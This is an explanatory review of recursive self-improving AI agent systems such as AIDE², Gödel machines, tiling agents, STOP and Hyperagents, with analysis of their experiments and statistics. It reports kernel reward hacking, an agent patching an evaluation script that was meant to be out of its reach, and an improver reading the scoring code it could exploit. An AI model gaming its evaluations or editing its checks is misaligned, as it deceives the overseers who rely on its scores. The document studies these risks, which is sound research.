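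These changes also helped with other models, but not always. In a test on ALE-Bench with $20 per task, AIDE₈₅ with Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, while AIDE₀ with the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796. Part of AIDE₈₅'s advantage in this test may come from a simple defect in AIDE₀, which ended 48 runs early because their prompts outgrew the model's limit. On MLE-Bench with Fable 5, AIDE₈₅ scored within one standard error of AIDE₀. A better scaffold may matter less when the model is already good at the task.

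Some of the accepted code had no effect. For example, one new rule penalised unusually high scores, to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs and found that it had never changed which solution was chosen.

A more serious issue is that an edit to the agent changed how part of the evaluation behaved, although the evaluation was supposed to be out of the agent's reach. The private scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and AIDE₈₅ contains a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the faulty evaluation instead of exploiting it, and the patch does seem harmless. But it could have raised the grade on that task without making the agent a better researcher. The held-out benchmarks don't have this problem, which is another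 reason to rely on them more than on the rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

### Less reward hacking

A system that selects agents by score might produce agents that raise their scores without improving real performance. Srikanth and colleagues tested this on kernels, small programs that do the heavy calculations on a graphics chip. An agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a real model's training program and measured its speed again. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speed-up in the training program or crashed there.

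Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ (about 21 cases) to 39% for AIDE₄₇ (about 15) and 32% for AIDE₈₅ (about 12). The human-built agent's rate was 39%, the same as AIDE₄₇'s. The fall from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, and AIDE₈₅'s lead over the human-built agent is only three cases.

The count also includes honest failures, since an agent could unintentionally write a kernel that works badly inside a larger program. The lower rate is good in either case. Its cause is unknown, but AIDE₈₅ adds a line to every code-writing prompt reminding the model that a private test will score its solution and that it should prefer approaches that generalise. If that line accounts for most of the fall, engineers could get the same benefit by adding it to their own prompts.

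Weco designed the experiment, supplied the baseline and reported the results, and it has a commercial interest in all three. To support its choice of baseline, the company compared its human-built agent with six others on FML-Bench, and its agent came first. But the margins among the leading agents were small relative to the noise, and the comparison left out the agent that the benchmark's creators had introduced. To its credit, Weco reports several unflattering or inconclusive results, including the one that matters most for recursive improvement.

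### Could the discovered agent do the improving?

Up to this point, a human-built agent had done all the improving. To test whether the discovered agents were also better improvers, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test, which compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent in the outer role. Both began with AIDE₄₇ as the inner agent, and each completed three runs of 50 steps.

The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent, AIDE₄₇, as the improver and 0.782 with the agent built by Weco's staff. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after roughly 20 steps, compared with roughly 40 for the human-built agent, a speedup that would be useful if it held up. But each agent had only three runs, and the results varied considerably between runs. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive, and it did not show that AIDE₄₇ was the better improver.

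AIDE₀ was never tested in the outer role, so the tie doesn't show that AIDE₄₇ is better at improving agents than the much simpler agent it descends from. If AIDE₀ had also reached about 0.78, the tie would mean only that the choice of outer agent makes little difference on these tasks.

There is some evidence for that possibility. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* rebuilt its outer agent from scratch on different software and kept the rest of the procedure unchanged. The resulting inner agent scored 1.45 points lower, with an uncertainty range from 7.85 lower to 4.65 higher. Both outer agents read the same sixteen failures and arrived at the same repair. The paper concludes that what the loop learns depends on the evidence, not on the agent that reads it. That conclusion is too strong, because an experiment with so wide a range could easily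 miss a difference of three or four points. Both outer agents also used the same procedure for locating faults and the same gate, so the experiment doesn't test whether those parts matter.

The outer role may also require different skills. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tests how well agents build other agents, found that a long total running time and long gaps between evaluations best predicted success. Weak agents settled on a minimal design and stopped developing it, and agents often ran out of time because they didn't track it. These are correlations, but they suggest why skill in the inner loop might not carry over to the outer one. AIDE² selected agents for making good use of a few dollars on one task. In the main run, by contrast, the outer agent got a new grade only about once every two hours and had to work out from it why a whole agent had succeeded or failed.

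Weco defines levels for self-improving systems. According to Noqta, a technology blog, the first is "net positive", a sustained series of improvements that generalise beyond the selection tasks and hold up against a fair human baseline at a fixed budget. Weco says AIDE² meets this standard, though near-ties on two benchmarks make that less clear. AIDE² has not reached the second level, "ignition". In the September paper, an agent moves to the outer role only if it runs the loop more effectively than the agent that produced it.

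*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) divides the second step further. It uses "positive recursive gain" for cases where a successor makes a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater one with the same work. "Recursive improvement" requires such gains across successive generations, with the same outer system and evaluator throughout. If AIDE₄₇'s apparent saving, from roughly 40 steps to roughly 20, were real, it would count as one positive recursive gain. Recursive improvement would still require several promotions in a row after that.

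### A slow loop above a fast one

Other designs change the improver during the run, but less often than they change the agent. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a skill file with instructions for its tasks. After failures, a fast loop rewrites this file in five stages. One model call diagnoses the worst failure, and others find related past edits, decide how many new versions to try, propose the edits and write them to disk. Each stage has its own instruction file. After every two rounds of the fast loop, a slow loop uses the same five stages to rewrite those instruction files.

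The slow loop needs a measure of how well the current instructions produce improvements. If U(s) is the score of skill s, and the instructions m turn it into K new versions s₁ to s_K, their productivity is the average gain:

P(m | s) = [(U(s₁) − U(s)) + … + (U(s_K) − U(s))] / K.

For example, a skill that scores 0.60 and whose new versions score 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61 has a productivity of 0. A skill that scores 0.50 and whose new versions score 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 has a productivity of 0.04. The system weighs both score and productivity when it chooses which skill to build on, so it may choose the second even though the first currently scores higher.

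A 31-billion-parameter open model reached 31.8% accuracy on OfficeQA, a test of reasoning over documents, with no skill file. Its accuracy rose to 48.9% with the fast loop alone and 55.3% with both loops. On SealQA, which tests reasoning with search, the figures were 29.2%, 37.2% and 45.3%. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the model reached 92.3% with the fast loop alone and 94.2% with both loops, a difference that one extra success in 52 attempts would produce.

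Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from the second loop to the rewritten instructions. But their fast-loop baseline also could try only one new version per round and couldn't borrow ideas from other branches. The results also vary a good deal. In a separate experiment, the full system ran for six fast rounds instead of five, with three slow updates instead of two, but scored 48.9% on OfficeQA, the same as the fast loop alone. The slow loop may well help, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

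An experiment by Qu and Lu, described in *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe* (2026), is a stronger hint that rewriting the search procedure can matter. Their outer loop wrote new search methods for an inner loop, an agent improving the training of a small language model. This produced five times the improvement of the inner loop alone, while adjusting the settings of the existing method produced almost none. The experiment covered only one task, so the factor of five may not hold elsewhere.

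In both designs something at the top stays fixed. In Wang and colleagues' design, the fixed parts are the roles of the five stages, the connections between them and the interval between slow updates. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) adds a third level, which revises the policy for when to switch methods, how much to spend and when to stop. Nothing revises this third level, and it cannot change the evaluator or the release gate. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) proposes a top agent that could also optimise the evaluator's prompt and the scoring function. Its gains would be harder to interpret, because a higher score could come from a better agent or from more lenient scoring.

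### One operation, repeated until nothing changes

Meta^n, a system by Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang, doesn't set the number of levels in advance. Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026) explains that it applies one unchanging operation, Ω, to its own products. Ω reads the code of the existing layers and the logs of what they did, then writes another layer. If Lₖ is the stack after k applications,

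Lₖ₊₁ = Ω(Lₖ),

and the process ends when another application makes no further difference. Ω is the fixed level, and the final stack is a mathematical fixed point.

According to DAIR.AI's summary, *Meta^n*, the argument for this design is that self-editing systems must leave some of their editing machinery unchanged to stay stable, which in practice limits them to about two levels. Because Ω never edits itself, the stack above it can grow without risking instability. DAIR.AI reports that Meta^n beat earlier self-improving agents on all eight families of benchmarks with two different models, and that it was the only method to score above zero on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The ARC-AGI-2 result is hard to weigh without the score, which could be barely above zero.

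Convergence shows only that Ω has run out of changes to make. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* gives an older example. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, can process its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it stops improving. A programmer with a new idea could still make it faster. Similarly, a deep stack from Meta^n may be evidence that Ω kept finding something to add, but not that a better Ω would have stopped at the same place.

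### What each level costs

Suppose it takes 100 task runs to grade one agent. To judge an improver, the system has to look at the agents it produces, say 100 of them. To judge something that improves improvers, it has to look at 100 improvers. At $5 per task run, the budget that Srikanth and colleagues used on two of their held-out benchmarks, the costs are:

| What the system judges | What it has to run | Task runs | Cost |
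|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 100 tasks | 100 | $500 |
| One improver | 100 agents | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| One improver of improvers | 100 improvers | 1,000,000 | $5 million |

With n levels, the number of task runs is 100ⁿ. This explains why the ignition test had only three runs per outer agent. If the final grades of repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, an experiment needs about

16σ²/δ²

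runs per outer agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ. To detect a difference as large as σ itself, Weco would have needed about 16 runs for each agent instead of three. That makes 32 runs of 50 steps, or 1,600 rewrites to grade.

Short early tests reduce the amount of evaluation needed. HarnessForge, for example, checks that a new scaffold works at all before running a full evaluation. Early tests can also narrow the field. With 100 agents and 100 tasks, if every agent takes 10 tasks and only the best 20 take the other 90, the total is 2,800 task runs instead of 10,000. However, a good agent can be dropped because it does badly on its first 10 tasks.

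Sharing evaluations saves far more. Each task run provides evidence about the agent that did the task, the improver that wrote the agent, and whatever wrote the improver. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) uses this idea by recording how useful each skill turned out to be and periodically having a model condense those records into at most five rules for writing skills. The upper level needs extra model calls but no extra task runs. With complete sharing, the three levels in the table could all learn from the same 10,000 task runs instead of needing a million.

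Researchers had already stacked optimisers in this way before language-model agents existed. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a model's weights w in steps whose size α someone has to choose. Kartik Chandra and colleagues, in *Gradient Descent: The Ultimate Optimizer* (2022), used gradient descent to adjust α as well, then to adjust the step size of that adjustment, and so on upwards. For the first added level, the rule is

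new α = α + κ × (current gradient × previous gradient),

where κ is the new top setting. If two gradients in a row point the same way, the steps were too short, so α grows. For example, take the function w²/2, whose gradient is w, and start at w = 10 with α = 0.1 and κ = 0.001. The first step leads to w = 9. Then α becomes 0.1 + 0.001 × 9 × 10 = 0.19, and the next step leads to 7.29 instead of 8.1.

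Someone still has to choose κ, or whatever setting is at the top, but Chandra and colleagues found that a poor choice did less damage in taller stacks. Every level learned from gradients computed during the same training run, and a gradient gives the direction in which to change a number. Agents don't have anything as informative, since you can't tell from a grade of 0.72 which line of a scaffold to rewrite.

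Shared evidence is also weaker. Suppose a system tries ten sets of instructions for its improver, and each set produces ten agents. If the agents' gains have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.016, so a true improvement of 0.01 per agent would be too small to detect reliably. The later sets would also start from better agents than the earlier ones. Shared evaluations can guide a search with little extra compute, but showing that one improver is better than another still requires a swap test.

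The money could also buy more computation for the inner agent. *Dalek* cites a comparison in which automatically rewriting scaffolds did not consistently beat giving the model more computation on each task with the same budget. AIDE² held the budget per task constant, but that budget excludes the cost of the search that found the better agent. If a search costs $50,000 and the new agent saves $1 per task, the search pays for itself after 50,000 tasks. To break even, a $5 million search one level higher would need to save $1 per task on 5 million tasks, or produce improvers good enough to make many later searches cheaper.

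## One program that edits its own improver

AIDE² kept its outer and inner agents in separate programs. Another design puts both roles in one program and lets that program edit all of its own code. A and M are then the same program, and one step of improvement runs

A′ = A(A, past results).

The A in front of the brackets makes the edit, and the A inside them is the text it edits. If the edit changes the code that makes edits, A′ will write its own successor by a different method, with no need for another program above it. Doing tasks and improving are still different jobs, but neither is a level above the other, because each can change the other.

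### How a program can hold its own source

A program can contain a complete description of itself if it uses that description in two ways. The mathematician John von Neumann worked this out in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. If the machine's description also had to describe itself, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. As Zhang and colleagues recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, he concluded that a self-copying system needs two parts, a machine that acts and a tape that describes the machine. The machine follows the tape as instructions for building a new machine, then copies the tape symbol by symbol and attaches the copy, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself.

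An English sentence can work the same way:

Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the same line again. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result. For any computation on the text of a program, some program carries out that computation on its own text. The computation could be printing the text, or finding the slowest part and writing a faster version.

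Coding agents can access their own source code more easily because it is stored in a folder, and they can open it like any other file. This gives them access to the scaffold but not the model, whose weights are usually stored on another company's servers. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that current language models have complete access to a description of themselves, let alone the ability to change it.

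The program also has to determine whether an edited version would be better, which is harder than getting access to its source. Zhang and colleagues prove that no procedure can determine this correctly for every possible edit.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposes a program that makes only the edits to itself that it can prove useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referential formulas inspired the design. The program starts with one part that deals with the outside world, perhaps badly, and another that searches for code to rewrite the program, along with a proof that running that code now would be useful. When the searcher finds both, the program runs the code, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

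"Pay off" has an exact meaning. Let U be the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, after the costs of all its computing. The searcher has to prove that

U(run the rewrite now) > U(keep the present code for now).

Keeping the present code includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side accounts for any rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose the present code would earn 100 points over the rest of the machine's life if it never changed. The searcher finds a rewrite that would earn 110, partly because deleting the searcher saves time. A greedy rule would accept it. But if further searching would soon lead to a version that earns 130, the right-hand side is 130, and the machine can't prove the inequality because it is false. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, in the sense that waiting for a better one would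 have been worth less.

The same reasoning explains why he says that all the "meta-levels" collapse into one. The Gödel machine needs only U, whereas a stack of improvers needs separate scores for the agent, the improver, and whatever improves the improver. If a rewrite speeds up bug fixing but cripples the searcher, its value under U already reflects the reward lost from later rewrites that the searcher won't find. A proof that the rewrite is worth making therefore covers its effects on later rewrites, and on the rewrites that those make possible.

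### What the proof takes for granted

The proof starts from axioms that people supply to the machine. These axioms describe how its hardware changes from one step to the next, what resources each operation uses, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may respond, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the program's initial code, and the utility function U.

The machine can change most of this. It may replace its axioms with theorems it has derived from them. It may even change U, but only if the new version is provably better according to the old one, so it can't simply adopt a function that gives huge rewards for nothing. It may also spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware if it can prove that this is worthwhile. It can't change some parts of memory, such as the clock, and the whole machine still follows one hardwired rule of operation, as Ashby argued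 every machine must. But the original standard of comparison survives mainly because the machine uses it to judge every proposed replacement.

The guarantee depends on the axioms. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine with an empty fridge at 8 pm, when the shops close at 8.30. It can't work out the best route in time, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying at home. If an axiom wrongly gave the closing time as 9.30, the machine might prove that it should spend another hour planning, and the shops would be closed when it arrived. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other, but a false closing time needn't contradict any other axiom. The axioms about the world, and about what counts as reward, also have to be true.

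### Why nobody runs one

For a coding agent, the axioms would have to describe how its language model and its users behave, and nobody can write such axioms precisely enough for a proof. Even a clearly useful edit, such as the search tool, would fail the test. Engineers can measure its benefit on 200 tasks, but they can't prove it because it depends on which files the model happens to open.

The search for proofs is also very slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short proof-writing programs before long ones. If the programming language has K instructions, a program w of length l gets the weight

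P(w) = K^(−l).

In phase i, the searcher runs each program w whose weight P(w) is at least 2^(−i) for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. Suppose there are 10 instructions to choose from, and the right program is 20 instructions long and needs 1,000 steps. Its weight is 10⁻²⁰, so it can't finish until 2^i reaches about 10²³. That phase can take up to about 10²³ steps, or about 3 million years at a billion steps per second.

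The usual notation for running time omits this delay, because the factor of 10²⁰ doesn't depend on the difficulty of the task. Schmidhuber criticises rival designs for hiding such constants and says that his machine, unlike theirs, can rewrite its own searcher. But the slow original searcher has to find the first rewrite. He leaves open which useful theorems people should add as axioms to give that searcher a head start.

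The searcher can never make some good rewrites, however fast it runs, because no proof of their benefit exists. Schmidhuber accepts this and argues that if a rewrite has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". The coding agent is a counterexample to that claim. People routinely improve software without proving anything, by trying a change and keeping it if it works.

### The difficulty from Löb's theorem

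Schmidhuber answers the worry that a later rewrite might be destructive by saying that the machine makes a rewrite only if it is provably useful for all the rewrites that follow. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, examines why a system may be unable to find such proofs. An agent "tiles" if its successors keep the properties it wants them to have, like a pattern repeating across a tiled floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, for agents that reason by strict proof and share the same axioms, trusting a successor means being able to prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

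Let T be the axioms and rules of inference that a parent agent uses. It acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster child that follows the same policy and also uses T. The parent can't go through all the child's future actions in advance, or it would hardly need the child. It knows only that whenever the child does something, T proves "this action is safe". To conclude that the action really is safe, the parent needs the step

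if T proves X, then X,

where X is the statement that the action is safe.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that T can prove this step for a statement X only if T can already prove X itself. The parent can therefore justify the step only for individual actions that T already proves safe. It can't get the general guarantee it would need to trust the child with decisions the parent hasn't foreseen.

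An extreme case shows why T can't have that guarantee. If X is "0 = 1", the step amounts to claiming that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T could prove its own consistency, it could also prove 0 = 1.

The Gödel machine seems to face this problem even in one of Schmidhuber's simplest examples. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort. A faster searcher finds later rewrites sooner, but this helps only if those rewrites are good. The machine can establish in advance only that it will have proved them good, and Löb's theorem prevents it from inferring from this alone that they are good. It might still prove that the speedup is worthwhile in another way, for instance if it could check every possible later rewrite separately.

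### Replies to the difficulty

A parent can trust a child that uses weaker axioms. If T₂ includes the axiom "whatever T₁ proves is true", an agent that uses T₂ can trust one that uses T₁. But the child then needs a still weaker system for its own child, so an agent that starts with ten levels of trust runs out after ten generations. The axioms therefore have the kind of regress that self-reference removed from the code.

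Designers could also leave T fixed and have the parent check only that each successor still requires a proof in T before it acts. The parent can verify this by reading the successor's code. This seems workable, but the parent then relies on T without proving that T is reliable, and no successor can replace T with a better system of reasoning.

The most promising reply is to give up certainty. Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove, but it doesn't stop an agent from being 99% confident in its successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents tile, but Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent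 chooses a policy for all possible observations instead of deciding again after each one.

These results assume, among other things, that an agent knows exactly what its later self will find best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated research note, shows that an error of ε in this knowledge carries over directly to the conclusion. Instead of "no self-modification looks better than staying the same", the result becomes "no self-modification looks better by more than ε", so the agent may still change itself in ways the original result ruled out. The problem goes away only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for all self-modifying actions at once.

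Small errors accumulate over repeated self-improvement. If each successor has an independent 1% chance of losing the property to be preserved, the probability that the property survives 100 successors is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A probabilistic agent avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but it needs either very high confidence in each step or an outside check that catches bad successors.

### STOP: an improver run on itself

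Practical systems replace the proof with a test. An early example is STOP, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at a conference the following year. Its improver, I, is a short program that takes another program and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions, and returns one. An improver is a program too, so STOP gives it its own code to improve:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

L is the language model, which doesn't change, and û is the score for improvers. Suppose an improver gets three programs that score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and returns versions that score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.75. The improver's own score is the average of the returned versions' scores, 0.60. An edited improver that returns versions averaging 0.65 scores higher.

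This score measures how well an improver works on other programs, and nobody tests directly whether it is good at improving improvers. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) justifies this with the intuition that an improver good at one will be good at the other, and that choosing the best improver for one round will help over many rounds. This intuition is plausible when every task is a programming task, but doubtful in general. Even on programming tasks, STOP improved with GPT-4 but not with weaker models.

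STOP also lets the improver read the source code of the scoring function. When the researchers replaced this code with a description in plain English, non-trivial improvements became less frequent. An improver can learn from the exact code what counts as success, but the same information would help it raise the score without doing the task.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a fixed instruction step and on the overlap between fixing bugs and editing an agent's code. That overlap disappears outside programming. An agent that became better at writing poetry, for example, would not necessarily become better at rewriting its own software.

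*Hyperagents* (Zhang and colleagues, version dated 3 November 2026) removes the fixed step. A hyperagent is one program with a task part, which does the tasks, and an improver part, which edits the whole program, including itself. Both parts start out very simple. The task part makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. The improver part can run commands and edit files, and its instruction is essentially "modify any part of the codebase". It also gets the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

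The outer process, including the archive of variants, is almost the same as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the rule for choosing parents compares each agent's score with the average score of the three best agents so far instead of with a fixed 50%, so the standard rises as the archive improves.

Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of task:

| Domain | What the agent does | What counts as success |
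|---|---|---|
| Coding | Changes a small codebase as instructed (Polyglot) | All tests pass |
| Paper review | Reads a machine-learning paper and predicts acceptance or rejection | Agreement with the conference's decision |
| Robotics | Writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot | How well the trained robot does the task |
| Mathematics grading | Grades solutions to Olympiad-level problems | Agreement with expert graders |

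Each method was run five times, and the reported scores are medians. In coding, 80 rounds raised the score on 50 training tasks from 0.140 to 0.340, and the score on the full benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 0.380 and 0.307, so the general design came close to matching the specialised one in coding.

A single run of 100 rounds covered both paper review and robotics. The scores below, with 95% intervals in brackets, come from test tasks that the agents never saw during the run.

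| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Improver frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

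The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 greatly overstates the improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the initial agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, since there are only two possible answers. A better baseline is the 0.630 scored by an AI reviewer that other researchers had designed by hand. The agent's lead over that reviewer is uncertain, because with 100 test papers the standard error of one agent's score is about 0.045. The score also measures agreement with past decisions, which isn't the same as good reviewing, and some of those decisions may have been in the underlying model's training data.

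In robotics, the training task was to make the robot walk forward, and the test task was to get its torso as high as possible. The obvious reward function rewards height, and with it the robot learns to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping would get the torso higher, but the robot has to crouch first, which lowers the reward. Hyperagents nearly always wrote reward functions that led to jumping, even though they had practised only on the walking task. Their median score of 0.372 is not far above 0.348, but the change in behaviour makes the result more convincing than the scores alone.

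### Does editing the improver help?

In the "improver frozen" runs, the initial improver made every edit, even if a new agent contained a changed improver. After 100 rounds, the median run still scored 0.0 on paper review. Hyperagents did clearly better in both domains, so letting the improver change made a large difference.

But the frozen improver had only two tools and a one-line instruction, so beating it doesn't show that a self-editing improver is better than a good fixed one. The customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison, because people had rewritten its instruction step for the new domains. Hyperagents had the higher median in both domains, but neither difference was statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that hyperagents did about as well as a system that people had adapted by hand, even though nobody had adapted the hyperagents.

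The reported significance tests also deserve some caution. They use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If each comparison pairs five runs with five others, the smallest possible p-value in an exact two-sided version is 0.0625, so the results reported as p < 0.05 must come from a one-sided test or an approximation. The intervals are easier to interpret. Those for hyperagents lie entirely above those for the frozen improver, for the version with no archive and for the original Darwin Gödel Machine, but overlap with those for the customised Darwin Gödel Machine.

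The edits are ones a sensible engineer might have tried. In one lineage, the reviewing agent was first told to be "rigorous and critical". This worked unreliably, so the instruction was replaced with a checklist of weaknesses followed by fixed decision rules. In robotics, an edit in round 8 added a list of the variables that exist in the simulator, which stopped the agent from inventing others.

The improver changed too. It began to read the test results before editing, recorded scores across generations, and planned bold changes early in a run and cautious ones near the end. In one case it detected that the reviewer was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. It also kept notes. According to one, generation 55 had the best accuracy but was too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and a later change had made the reviewer far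 too lenient.

The program added a memory and a score tracker without being asked. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that capable systems may develop such machinery on their own. It could equally well reflect the training of the improver's language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had presumably learned from a lot of software in which people log results and keep notes. An engineer could have put both features into the first version, which might have removed some of the advantage over the frozen improver.

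### Moving the improver to a new task

A high task score can come from a good task part, a good improver or luck. To measure the improver alone, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver M gets k attempts to produce better task agents, starting from an agent A. Validation scores decide which attempt is best, and then

imp@k = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of A).

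If A scores 0.20 and the agent chosen after 50 attempts scores 0.45, imp@50 is 0.25. M stays the same throughout, so the measure doesn't mix M's skill at improving task agents with its skill at improving itself.

Zhang and colleagues then took hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robotics and gave them a domain they had never seen, mathematics grading. They picked one hyperagent from each of the five runs. They did not necessarily take the highest scorer. They looked for the one whose descendants had improved on it most, and gave less weight to distant descendants:

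G = average over descendants of (descendant's score − own score) × 0.6^d,

where d is the number of generations between them. For example, take an agent that scores 0.50, with one child at 0.60, another at 0.50 and a grandchild at 0.70. Their contributions are 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.060, 0 and 0.20 × 0.36 = 0.072, so G is 0.044. This rule favours agents that seem to be good parents, and it uses no scores from the new domain.

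The transferred hyperagents scored 0.0 on mathematics grading at first. Over 50 rounds with their improver held fixed, they produced graders with a median score of 0.630. Zhang and colleagues also transferred each part separately to find out which was responsible for the improvement.

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
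| Task part only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

This is the best evidence in the paper. The weakest run with a transferred improver scored 0.54, about as good as the best run without one (0.56) and far better than the other nine. The improvers had learned something that was useful outside the domains where they evolved. Agents transferred from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of 0.0, so the instructions that people had written for paper review and robotics did not help with grading.

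The score of zero again reflects answers in the wrong format. According to one evolved grader's notes, the two most common grades each account for about 35% of solutions, so an agent that always gave one of those grades in the right format would score about 0.35. That could explain more than half of the 0.630. Still, a grader that other researchers designed by hand scored 0.670 on the same test, and the transferred improvers came close to that score within 50 rounds.

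The experiment resembles a swap test, since the old and new improvers start from the same task agent and get the same number of rounds. But an evolved improver may make many more calls to the language model in each round, up to a time limit, so part of its advantage could come from the extra computing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a comparison at equal cost as a natural next step.

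### Does the improvement compound?

A better improver matters most if its advantage grows. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues let the transferred hyperagents continue to edit everything, including their improver, for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. The transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), and those that started from the simple initial program reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference was not statistically significant.

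With editing of the improver switched off, the transferred improvers had a large head start after 50 rounds. With editing switched on and more time, the runs that started without them nearly caught up. Zhang and colleagues rightly point out that gains become harder at higher scores, and they argue that their results support the possibility of compounding. The results fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, in which every run finds much the same useful practices and then approaches the same limit.

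In another test, they combined a transferred improver with the hand-designed grader. The best agent after 200 rounds scored 0.700, against 0.670 for the original grader. On the full benchmark, the new agent's accuracy was 0.601 against 0.561, but the average error in its grades fell only from 0.178 to 0.175. Most of the gain came from solutions that deserved an intermediate grade, which the original grader too often marked as fully correct or worthless. The new grader recognised 43 almost-correct solutions instead of 13, but was somewhat worse at recognising fully correct ones. So an evolved improver can still improve a strong agent, although they evaluated only one discovered agent on the full benchmark.

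### What stayed fixed, and an attempt to free one more part

| Part of the system | Could the hyperagent edit it? |
|---|---|
| Task part: prompts, tools, reading of answers, number of model calls | Yes |
| Improver part: instructions, memory, records, analysis of results | Yes |
| Rule for choosing parents | No, except in one preliminary experiment |
| Evaluator and task data | No |
| Underlying language models | No |
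| Number of rounds and time limit per round | No |

Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. They say that every system has some fixed boundary and claim only to have moved it outward. Of the four letters, the program could edit A and M but not E and S.

In the preliminary experiment, which had five runs on paper review and robotics, the hyperagents could also edit S. It started as a rule that picked parents at random. Scores are averages over the two domains, and the initial agent scored 0.030.

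| Rule for choosing parents | Test score |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Designed by people and fixed | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences was significant, so the order could be due to chance. What the hyperagents wrote is more interesting than how they scored. Within a few rounds, every run replaced random choice with a version of a well-known method that adds a bonus for agents the system has rarely tried:

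priority = score + c × √(log(all children + 1) / (own children + 1)).

The number c sets the weight of the bonus. With 20 children in the archive, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 1.74c, and an agent with four gets 0.78c. Later versions added bonuses for variety and recency and raised c by 40% when scores stopped changing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these additions made the rules complicated and fragile. The set-up may also have contributed, because the newest agent chose the parents for the whole archive, so one bad edit to the rule could misdirect the next round for every lineage. A bad edit to an improver affects only its descendants.

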